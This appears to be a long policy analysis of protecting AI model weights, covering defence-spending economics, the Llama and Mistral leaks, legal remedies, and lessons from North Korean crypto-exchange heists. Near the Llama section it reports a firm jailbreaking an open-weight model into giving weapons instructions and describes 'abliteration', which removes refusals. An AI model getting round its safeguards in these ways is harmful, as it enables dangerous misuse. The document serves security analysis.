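This is a strong argument for patience, and it may not be unusual. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible damage. He re-examines that result for damage that starts at a tipping point, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. In Pindyck's model, a year's delay adds a year's pollution, but a developer that waits a year to protect its weights might lose the whole model.

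The worked example can include both effects. Suppose an outside source will reveal after four periods whether the thief exists. If the developer can pay for its defence one period at a time, it should defend for four periods and continue only if there is a thief, at an expected cost of 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. But if the defence is a building, the developer must pay the full 20 to have it from the start. The alternative is to go unprotected for four periods, then spend 16 only if the thief exists and has not yet succeeded. With a one-time loss of 40.5, waiting has an expected cost of about 15, so it is better than paying 20 immediately. With a loss of 200, waiting has an expected cost of about 62, so paying immediately is better.

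Irreversible spending can therefore justify a delay even when the loss is also irreversible, provided that useful information is coming and the loss is not too large, but it does not justify delaying cheap measures that the developer could easily undo. Nevo gave an example in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure that each one will not leak them, the chance that none of them will is 0.98⁵⁰, or a little over a third. By the same calculation, cutting the number of employees with access to ten raises that chance to 82%. The developer can restore access later if the restriction proves unnecessary, so it has little reason to wait for a theft before restricting access.

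Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reaches a compatible result. A policy-maker should start with a smaller investment if it may be unable to reduce it later, and a larger one if it may be unable to increase it later. A developer considering a secure data centre faces both problems, and Viscusi finds that the best initial investment can then be either larger or smaller than it would be without them.

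### When the whole asset is at stake

A different objection comes from Böhme and Moore's weakest link model. A defender in the model that had only one chance to choose its defences, and was very unsure which attacks were cheap, did best to buy none. A developer that has only one chance to protect its weights might seem to have the same reason not to spend.

In the model, each attack costs the defender only $25,000, while all 25 defences together cost $55,000 a round, so it is cheaper to give up and accept the attacks. If an attack instead took the whole $1 million asset, the full set of defences would cost 5.5% of the asset's value. For a single round, the defences would be worth buying whenever the chance of a theft was above 5.5%.

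A larger gain also makes more attacks worthwhile. With only $25,000 to gain, the attacker ignores the more expensive attacks, but the defender cannot tell which those are. With $1 million to gain, every attack is profitable, because even the most expensive is estimated to cost only $39,000. The defender no longer needs to know which attack is cheapest, because it has to block them all, and buying only some of the defences achieves nothing.

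With full protection, the defender would still lose $5,000 a round, because the asset's earnings of $50,000 a round would not cover its defences. These losses would take 200 rounds to equal the cost of one theft, so protection is better than surrender. But a developer would have reason to question whether to train a model that could not earn enough to pay for its own protection.

A stronger version of the objection is that an incomplete defence may be poor value against a thief who keeps trying. Blocking all 25 attacks is enough only if the list is complete and every defence works, and RAND judged that nobody could build its highest security level in 2024. In the worked example, a defence that stops half of thefts cuts the thief's chance of success from 20% to 10% per period, but over 20 periods the thief still succeeds 88% of the time. With a loss of 200, and assuming the developer stops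 paying for the defence once the model is stolen, the expected cost is about 102, slightly more than with no defence. If the defence stops 90% of thefts, the expected cost falls to about 52.

Early spending is therefore easiest to justify against attackers the developer can keep out. A partial defence may only delay theft by the most capable states, but the delay can still be worth paying for if the weights lose value in the meantime or the developer uses the time to finish a better defence.

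### The cost to outsiders

The calculations above include only the developer's losses, but a stolen model can also harm people who have no connection with the company. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this concerned him most. He said that if someone can use a model to do something terrible, it makes little difference that the developer has a more capable one a few months later.

A developer that runs its own model can at least watch for such misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned the accounts. A developer can't stop a thief this way, because someone running a stolen copy doesn't need an account. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A thief could bypass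 the safeguards on stolen weights too.

Suppose that 30 of the loss of 200 in the worked example falls on the developer and 170 on everyone else. Leaving the model undefended costs the developer an expected 0.5 × 0.988 × 30, or about 15, which is less than the 20 it would spend on a defence. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore not defend the model. This decision saves it about 5 but is bad for society, because it imposes an expected loss of about 84 on everyone else.

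People disagree about how much harm a theft would cause outside the company, partly because freely available models also have benefits. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open-weight models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. For example, CBS News reports that when Hugging Face was attacked, it used open-weight models to investigate after the safeguards on closed ones blocked its work. Some defenders might benefit in the same way if a thief published stolen weights, but not if the thief kept them secret, as an intelligence agency probably would.

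The harm also depends on which models people can already download. If the stolen model is no more dangerous than the best open-weight models, its theft may add little to the risk outsiders face, and the developer's own losses are a reasonable guide to how much it should spend. But if the model has dangerous abilities that no open-weight model can match, a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little and too late.

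## Whether leaked weights can be recalled: the Llama leak

The case for early spending depends on the claim that nobody can take back copied weights. Meta had to try to take back its own in March 2023, when someone posted its first Llama model online a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. This is the best-documented leak of a large company's weights, and few developers have more money or lawyers to respond with.

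### How the model got out

In November 2022, Meta openly released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and shut it down three days later after critics showed that it invented research papers and produced offensive text. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed that reaction for the restrictions on Llama. The New York Times (2023) adds that Meta's legal and policy teams had warned against an open release because people might misuse the model and Meta would be blamed.

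On 24 February 2023 Meta announced Llama in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, Meta decided each application separately, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Approved applicants downloaded the files to their own machines, and after that Meta had no technical means of preventing further copies.

The New York Times reports that Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers, and The Decoder relays numerous Reddit comments that the company granted access without asking much. With that many recipients, even very trustworthy ones, a leak was close to certain. If each of 4,000 people has a 99.9% chance of keeping the files private, the chance that all of them do is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

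On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model. Torrent users download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had both versions, confirmed to The Verge that the leaked files matched the official ones (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

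Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from, but said some people had tried to get around its approval process. Al-Sibai thought the most likely source was someone given early access (*Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*).

### What the takedowns removed

Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. Within days Meta was asking websites to remove the copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one GitHub user's copy had already gone offline, and that the head of Hugging Face was warning people not to upload the weights.

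The largest known removal followed Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which an agent sent to GitHub on 20 March. The agent named one repository, llama-dl, which allegedly hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had copied the repository many times, and the agent said most of the copies infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

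One letter had removed 403 pages from a major website, but it did not affect the torrent or the files people had already saved. By this time outsiders had made the model easier to run. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

Users can fit the 65-billion-parameter model on one A100 by storing each parameter in one byte instead of the usual two. This shrinks the model from 130 gigabytes to 65, within the 80 gigabytes of memory on the largest A100, but makes it somewhat less accurate. The 13-billion-parameter version needs only 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Willison's laptop had 64 gigabytes of memory.

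The takedowns probably most affected the people least likely to misuse the model. Stanford researchers who had built a chatbot called Alpaca from Llama held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but an anonymous spammer had no reason to do the same. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Llama was "in the worst place of all", still closed to most of the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

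With its requests, Meta may have kept the model off the most convenient sites for a while and reminded companies that they had no licence to build products on it, but it did not regain control of the model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to keep Llama private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### What Meta did next

Meta defended its release strategy from the start, telling Vice that it balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

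On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, pressed Meta to change course in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They said that Meta should have known the model would spread, and that criminals would always be able to use it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had learned from the leak. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers, which would have kept the weights inside the company.

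The following week, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta instead wanted to make the next version available for commercial use. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and business, as Confino (2023) reported that day in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. Anyone could now download the weights, although Meta restricted their use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

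One explanation is that the leak taught Meta that it could not control its weights and might as well publish them. Goldman's account partly supports this. LeCun told her that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, and that people wrote in urging them to open it. The executives then held weekly calls to debate what to do with the next version, and Zuckerberg had decided by midsummer. Meserole's point also applies, because once malicious users had the first model, keeping it closed mainly inconvenienced everyone else.

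The other explanation is that Meta had leaned towards openness all along. When LeCun discussed joining in 2013, he first asked whether he could publish his work, and Zuckerberg assured him that he could. Meta also released Galactica openly. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), which announced the restricted version, already described Meta as "publicly releasing" the model as part of a commitment to open science. A few months later, LeCun told The New York Times, in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the open platform would win, but given this history he hardly needed a leak to persuade him.

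Meta's long-standing preference for open release explains the decision to open Llama 2 better than the leak does, since the preference predates the leak and the company reaffirmed it within days. The leak probably made the decision easier by showing Meta how many people wanted the model and some of what happened when they had it. Nobody outside the company can say whether Llama 2 would have been open without the leak.

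Either way, Meta stopped trying to keep the Llama models to itself rather than learning to guard their weights better. It could afford to do this because it earned its money from advertising. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. OpenAI or Anthropic could not follow Meta's example without giving away much of what they sell. Even for Meta, openness had the drawback that competitors could build on its work. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built models on Llama that were more advanced and took fewer resources to create.

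### How far the case applies to frontier models

Llama leaked from people whom Meta had allowed to have it, so the case is weak evidence of how easily an intruder could break into a developer's systems. It is much better evidence of what happens after weights leak, because copies can be shared in the same way whether an approved researcher or an intruder made the first one. A developer that had guarded its weights well would have no better way to recover them from a torrent.

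The model's abilities limit the comparison more. RAND counted Llama among the most capable models of its time. *LLaMA*, the paper describing it, claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks and that the largest version could compete with the best models then described in research papers. But GPT-3 was almost three years old, and OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the torrent appeared. Llama was also a base model, not yet trained to hold a conversation. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that Zuckerberg defended openness partly on the grounds that such systems were still limited, and accepted that the policy would need another look if AI became superintelligent.

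Some people predicted serious harm, including the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Others doubted it. The Verge quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had heard for some time that a wave of malicious use was coming but could find no documented cases. In June, the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning told VentureBeat that Llama's release had made little difference to the spread of language models, because an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one.

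The recorded misuse was mostly unpleasant rather than dangerous. The senators mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. A 4chan user ran Llama as a chatbot that others prompted to write hate speech, though he said he had obtained his copy legitimately. Stanford withdrew its public demonstration of Alpaca after a researcher got it to explain, among other things, how to dispose of a body. The leak also let researchers examine the inner workings of a strong model and let businesses adapt one to their own needs. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, supported neither the leak nor its methods. She told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make future sharing harder.

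It is therefore reasonable to think that the leak did little harm, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The developer has no record of what people do with the model on private machines, and a fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it. The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against a disaster than against a large amount of extra spam.

The Llama leak is also evidence about a model from early 2023. Developers now restrict some models because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the harmless years since the Llama leak are a poor guide to what would happen if one of these models leaked. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got past the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 in a week by conversing with it, and that the model then gave instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, including sarin. This shows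 that the safeguards failed but doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked. Such failures matter more as models become more capable.

Users can also completely remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, a process known as abliteration. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that every open-weight model has a version with that tendency removed. Searching for abliteration on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

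Manning's argument also doesn't apply to a model whose dangerous abilities no freely available model can match. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised another difficulty in the week of the leak. He wrote that nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so every widely distributed model gives someone another chance to find a dangerous ability in it.

### The Mistral leak

Another set of weights leaked in a similar way less than a year later. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a strong, unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was compressed, and Mistral had marked it so that it could be traced.

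Mensch made little effort to recall the leaked model. He suggested on the download page that the poster might credit Mistral, and said in the announcement that the company had made good progress since. Mistral could be relaxed because it already published some of its models and had better ones on the way. Like Meta, it lost its weights through someone it had chosen to trust, and neither case shows how a developer would cope if a thief stole its best closed model.

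### Remedies after a leak

A developer that has lost control of its weights can only act on the people who hold them, the websites that host them and the computers that run them. How much this achieves depends on whether the weights are public or held secretly by a state.

| Remedy | Against a public leak | Against a state's secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown requests | Remove copies from cooperative websites | No effect, as there is nothing to take down |
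| Lawsuits | Deter companies and other identifiable users | Might reach a company that sells products based on the weights |
| Sanctions | Little effect on anonymous users | Make theft more costly, but leave the copy in place |
| Limits on computing power | Slow down users of very large models | Restrict how many copies the state can run |

Takedown requests in the United States rest on copyright law, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them and copyright normally requires a human author. A user who disputes a request can have the material restored after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The owner also has to find the copies, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints that are as specific as possible. Meta's requests were also embarrassing because it was relying on copyright to protect Llama while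 arguing against others' use of copyright, as Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* noted, citing Business Insider.

Trade-secret law is a better fit for model weights than copyright, because it protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. In extraordinary cases, an American court can order officers to seize stolen material before the accused hears of the case, to stop it from spreading. This is the closest thing to a recall, but it only works if the developer finds the thief before the thief shares the file. After a public leak, the person who leaked the weights remains liable, but the weights are no longer secret, so the developer would struggle to win a case against the thousands of people who downloaded them later.

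Legal threats can still work on people who can be identified and found. Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives* says that a project called Heretic removed its versions of Llama after a legal notice on Meta's behalf. This is weak evidence, since the article summarises a forum post. Foreign governments are harder to threaten. They are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and no judge could send officers to search a foreign intelligence agency's data centre. Goldman relays a Reuters report from November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use. If a foreign government passed stolen weights to a company, a court might still keep that company's products out of the American market.

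A government can impose sanctions on foreign hackers and the companies that profit from their work, freezing their assets or cutting them off from American suppliers. It first has to identify them, which is hopeless for most users of a torrent and slow after a secret theft. Sanctions do nothing about weights already taken, so they mainly help by discouraging the next theft, and they work best when the government has made the threat credible beforehand.

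**Limits on computing power** leave the thief with the file but restrict what the thief can do with it. Biderman called hardware the "number one constraint" on using the largest Llama model. Users eased that constraint within weeks, however, and anyone could rent a suitable processor for a few dollars an hour. Limits would do more to slow the spread of a frontier model. Holding one terabyte of weights takes at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is beyond most amateurs. Cloud companies would still have to check what their customers were running.

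A state has its own data centres, so restricting its purchases of advanced processors would only reduce the scale at which it could use a stolen model. Suppose it can spare 10,000 processors, enough to hold 769 copies of a one-terabyte model. If export controls cut that to 1,000 processors, it can still hold 76 copies. The cut would severely limit a plan to run the model for millions of customers or set thousands of copies to work on research, but it would make little difference to a small team that wanted the model's help with one weapon or cyberattack.

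## What irreversible thefts taught cryptocurrency exchanges

A state that keeps stolen weights to itself is almost beyond the reach of courts and takedown requests. Cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold and trade digital coins for their customers, have dealt with a similar thief for years. TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen coins, estimates that North Korean hackers have taken about $12.8 billion in 100 thefts since 2017, according to Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. The victims of the largest thefts have recovered very little. Unlike AI developers, exchanges have therefore had many large, nearly irreversible losses to learn from.

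### Why a transfer is final

Every cryptocurrency transfer goes into a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. Owners control their coins with a private key, a secret number used to sign instructions to move them. The computers accept any correctly signed instruction, even if a thief signed it. Once they have confirmed a transfer, the victim cannot cancel it, because nobody runs the ledger as a bank runs its accounts. The computers' operators could agree to rewrite the ledger, as most of Ethereum's did after a large theft in 2016, but this is extremely rare.

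Some coins have a company in charge of them. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar, and the issuer can typically block a thief from moving it. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that one issuer, BitGo, moved $27.8 million from a hacker's wallet back to the victim without the hacker's consent. Another issuer, Circle, has agreed to create new coins to replace frozen ones and give them to the American authorities if a court approves, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*.

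Bitcoin and ether, the two best-known cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could freeze stolen coins. Investigators can watch stolen bitcoin move because the ledger is public, but they usually can't stop it until the thief sends it to a company willing to freeze it. Thieves try to avoid a freeze by using mixers, which combine many people's coins so that it is hard to tell whose went where.

Thieves who take stablecoins have a reason to exchange them quickly, because stablecoins can be frozen. In the largest theft of 2026, the hackers spent nearly 20 minutes swapping $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, according to an analysis by the tracing company Chainalysis, summarised in HeadTopics' *North Korea Linked to Crypto Theft of About $6.4 Billion, Chainalysis Says*. They gave up about 12% of the value for an asset that nobody could freeze. The first freezes came less than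 an hour after the theft began.

### Ronin, Bybit and Binance

In 2022 hackers took $625 million from the Ronin Network, which handled transactions for the online game Axie Infinity and was not an exchange. Fortune (2023) describes the theft as the most prominent North Korean one of a record year.

The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. Employees had to approve large transfers, and they unknowingly approved one to the thieves because their screens showed a normal payment, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026). The hackers had exploited a weakness in free software that Bybit used to protect customers' deposits (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, *Cyber Heist*). Employees realised something was wrong only after the coins were gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Five days after the theft, the FBI blamed a North Korean operation that it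 calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that 3.84% of the money was frozen and investigators had lost track of 27.59%, according to MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025). They could still trace the rest but could not necessarily recover it. By October 2026 they had lost track of about 90%, and Bybit had frozen or recovered a negligible share, according to Globes. Bybit has sued North Korea in an American court, though experts told the newspaper that collecting the money from Pyongyang was a fantasy. The company survived by borrowing from other exchanges to cover its shortfall, according to Benjamin's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft*.

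Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about four times as much on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) relays the company's account. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed software that hackers had tampered with. Binance's security team caught the problem, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the hackers had learned his role and the names of colleagues who worked on the systems that hold customers' coins.

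In September the hackers offered another engineer a fake job. After two rounds of interviews, he downloaded a coding test onto his work computer, and it installed malicious software that Binance's security tools did not recognise. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of two more engineers, one of whom they had targeted in June. Nine days later they reached the service that signs Binance's transfers and authorised their own.

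Two days later, the FBI attributed this theft to TraderTraitor as well, in an alert quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The North Korean leader's sister called the claim a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

Binance has had more help with recovery than Bybit did. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says the United States had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion by 23 November. That is nearly half of the loss, but most of it was only frozen. The first money to reach Binance was the $27.8 million from BitGo, less than 0.5% of its loss. According to The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026), the tracing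 company Elliptic found another $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft and thought the thieves had probably cashed out very little.

Other thefts in 2026 were much smaller. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) lists $387 million stolen from the exchange Bitget in September, $320 million from Liquid Network, $295 million from Drift and $293 million from Kelp. TRM attributes the Drift and Kelp thefts to North Korea, and Chainalysis saw money from Bitget and Binance mixing in the same wallets.

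### Whether the industry learned

Annual losses suggest that it did not. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* gives the amounts that North Korean groups stole, using Chainalysis's estimates up to 2025 and TRM's for 2026:

| Year | Stolen by North Korean groups | Largest theft described above |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million | |
| 2018 | $522 million | |
| 2022 | $1.65 billion | Ronin, $625 million |
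| 2023 | $661 million | |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion |
| 2026, to October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion |

Losses in dollars also depend on the price of coins. Fortune attributed much of the drop in 2023 to lower prices. The totals depend heavily on one theft a year. Excluding Ronin, Bybit and Binance, North Korea stole about $1.0 billion in 2022, $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.1 billion in 2026, which is not a clear trend, although the largest theft grew tenfold.

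Frances points out that, excluding the Binance theft, the industry's losses to all attackers in the first ten months of 2026 were about 5% lower than a year earlier. This comparison makes the industry look better than it should because the 2025 figure still includes the Bybit theft. Excluding both thefts, losses more than doubled, from $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion. The number of incidents rose from 120 to 325, so the average theft became slightly smaller.

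The amounts stolen by everyone except North Korea are better evidence of learning. According to crypto.news (2026), TRM attributes 22% of the value stolen in 2022 to North Korea, and 64% in 2025. Fortune puts the 2022 total at nearly $4 billion, and Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports that TRM's total for 2025 was $2.7 billion. Other thieves therefore took about $3 billion in 2022 and about $1 billion in 2025.

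Chainalysis attributes more of the 2022 losses to North Korea and counts $3.4 billion in thefts for 2025, a total that CoinGeek's *2025’s crypto criminals* cites. By Chainalysis's figures, the amount stolen by other thieves fell less, from about $2.3 billion in 2022 to $1.4 billion in 2025. Lower prices cannot explain the fall, because Bitcoin was worth far more in 2025 than in 2022.

One explanation is that companies learned to stop ordinary criminals but not a determined state, and another is that criminals moved on to easier victims. Thieves broke into individuals' own wallets 158,000 times in 2025, roughly three times as often as in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). Both explanations may be true, since criminals are more likely to target individuals when companies are harder to rob. The improvement may not have lasted, because TRM's figures imply that other thieves took about $1.3 billion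 in the first ten months of 2026.

The industry's two best-known precautions are offline storage and multi-party approval. A "hot" wallet is connected to the internet so that an exchange can pay customers quickly, while a "cold" wallet keeps its private keys offline. Multi-party approval requires several people to sign a transfer, so a thief cannot move funds with one stolen key. Bybit used both precautions, but the hackers got around them by deceiving the people who held the keys instead of stealing the keys. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, lists the theft as a compromise of a cold wallet.

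TRM found that the biggest losses of 2023 to 2025 came increasingly from stolen keys, compromised approvers and outside suppliers, rather than from flaws in the programs that run on blockchains. Attackers also turned from "bridges", which move coins between blockchains, to exchanges. This is how attackers behave in Böhme and Moore's weakest link model. Companies may have made the earlier targets safer, but a state with enough time and staff could look for another way in.

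Offline storage might still limit the damage. The Block's *Binance*, a favourable analysis of the exchange, estimates that Binance lost about 4.4% of its holdings. WazirX lost close to half of its reserves in an earlier theft, and Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down. Binance's loss was the smallest share in any exchange theft for which an estimate is possible. This may be because it kept most coins out of the thieves' reach, or just because it is very large.

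#### Learning by the victims

Several companies suffered more than one theft. North Korean hackers repeatedly broke into the exchanges Bithumb and Youbit, according to Finance.ua. Bitget lost $100 million in April 2025 and almost four times as much seventeen months later. Abrosimova's *Bitcoins stolen from Binance laundered by Chipmixer* describes the theft of 7,000 bitcoins from Binance in 2019.

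A single successful theft may cause a record loss, but it is weak evidence about how good an exchange's defences are, so these cases do not show that the victims learned nothing. Large exchanges are under constant attack, and Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 alone. If each attempt had an independent 98% chance of failing, an exchange that faced 58 would still have about a 69% chance of losing money.

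After the June intrusion, Binance's security team dealt with the infected computer and the exposed credentials, which would have been enough if the hackers had gained nothing else. But the hackers also knew who worked on the company's wallets, and the team could not undo that. It would have had to watch those employees much more closely, or change what their computers could reach, to make that knowledge less useful.

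After the October theft, Binance closed the routes the hackers had used, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, and tightened its controls on employees' devices. It is too early to know whether these reforms will work against a thief who takes a different route.

#### Learning by their rivals

Other exchanges could study the Bybit theft without losing money themselves. Binance had twenty months to do so before the same North Korean group robbed it by a broadly similar method. In both thefts, the hackers deceived employees and got the exchange's own approval system to release the money. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security company NyxLab, asked why Binance did not have stronger approval controls, since one signature seemed to have given the hackers unlimited access to a wallet. CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* quoted him the day after the theft, before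 Binance had published its findings.

The Binance hackers, however, exploited EIP-7702, a feature that lets the owner of an Ethereum account allow a program to spend from it. Ethereum added this feature in May 2025, after the Bybit theft, so studying that theft would not have revealed the danger. Exchanges could have learned of it from OpenZeppelin's review of the previous year's security problems, published in January 2026, which had a section on attacks that used EIP-7702.

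Exchanges and their partners seem to have learned more about responding to thefts. Within a day of the Binance theft, they had frozen almost half of the stolen money, compared with less than 4% two months after the Bybit theft. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* describes a network of more than 30 exchanges and other services that alerts members when stolen coins reach them, before anyone can withdraw the money.

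Part of the difference is luck. Bybit lost mostly ether, which no issuer can freeze, while the Binance thieves took large amounts of stablecoins. The industry has also left thieves some ways to move stolen funds. THORChain, a service that exchanges one cryptocurrency for another, converted most of the money stolen from Bybit and Kelp because none of its operators would block the transfers. The Binance hackers used it too.

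### How stolen coins differ from stolen weights

Exchanges nearly meet the conditions under which learning from attacks should work. Most of the large ones survive their losses, they can see what the thieves took, and they face enough attacks to use what they learn. Their record is therefore a fairly favorable test of learning from breaches, but the results against the most capable attackers are discouraging.

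A theft of coins is hard to miss because the coins leave the owner's wallet. Binance did not stop the intruders who had controlled its engineers' computers for nine days, but it could hardly overlook the missing $6.3 billion. A developer might never notice that someone had copied its weights, which is a strong reason not to wait for a theft before acting.

Money is also replaceable. Binance replaced 98% of the stolen assets from its own funds within five days, and its customers' coins were then as worth protecting as before. An exchange that can refill its reserves can suffer the same kind of loss again, however large the first. An AI developer still has its model after a theft, so it avoids the immediate crisis that an exchange faces, but no amount of money can restore its sole control of the model. A thief can also take a small share of an exchange's coins, whereas a copy of the weights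 contains the whole model. The exchanges' ability to recover is therefore little evidence of whether a developer could.

The public ledger gives victims of coin theft a third advantage. Analysts linked the Binance theft to North Korea within a day, partly by tracking the coins, and other companies could block the wallets involved. No ledger records who holds or runs a copy of the weights. Even if one did, no one could cancel a stolen copy the way a stablecoin issuer can cancel a token and create another. The issuer built that power into the coin before the theft, and ordinary weight files have no equivalent.

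Thieves must also do something visible with stolen coins to benefit from them. Each time they try to exchange coins for money, they risk sending the coins to a company that will freeze them. But someone with stolen weights can use the model immediately, without selling it. The partial recovery of stolen coins is therefore no reason to expect partial recovery of stolen weights.

Exchanges also have many more attacks to learn from than AI developers do. With 325 incidents in ten months, a company can compare methods and see which defences fail, but almost no thefts of model weights are publicly known.

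Stolen cryptocurrency, like stolen model weights, can harm people outside the company that was robbed. Senators Warren and Reed quote a US intelligence assessment that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its military development. Binance compensated its customers, but it will not compensate people threatened by North Korea's weapons. An exchange that has fully recovered from a theft may therefore still spend too little on security, like a developer that counts only its own losses.

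AI developers have an important advantage over exchanges. Their customers need only the model's answers, so the weights rarely have to leave the developers' own data centres. An exchange exists partly to send coins out, often in huge amounts. When Binance reopened withdrawals after the theft, it paid out $4.65 billion in the first nine and a half hours. A large theft can therefore look like ordinary business for long enough to succeed, and the Binance hackers moved most of the money in about 20 minutes.

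Weights are also slow to move. Copying one terabyte at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, or over nine days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed. Exchanges' failure to stop North Korea may therefore make protecting weights look harder than it is, provided the developer sets such limits before a theft begins.

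## How fast stolen weights lose value

An AI developer can't replace stolen weights as Binance replaced its customers' coins, but it can train a better model. Some people would say this gives the developer a second chance, because it can use what it learned from the theft to protect the next model. They would add that rivals and open-weight models catch up within months, so a stolen copy soon gives the thief little it couldn't have had anyway. If they are right, a theft compromises one model in a series, and learning from breaches could still work.

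### How soon others catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. All three organisations estimate how long ago the leading models were about as good as a follower's best model is now.

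AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a Chinese model that was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: open-weight and closed models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
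| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI: open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

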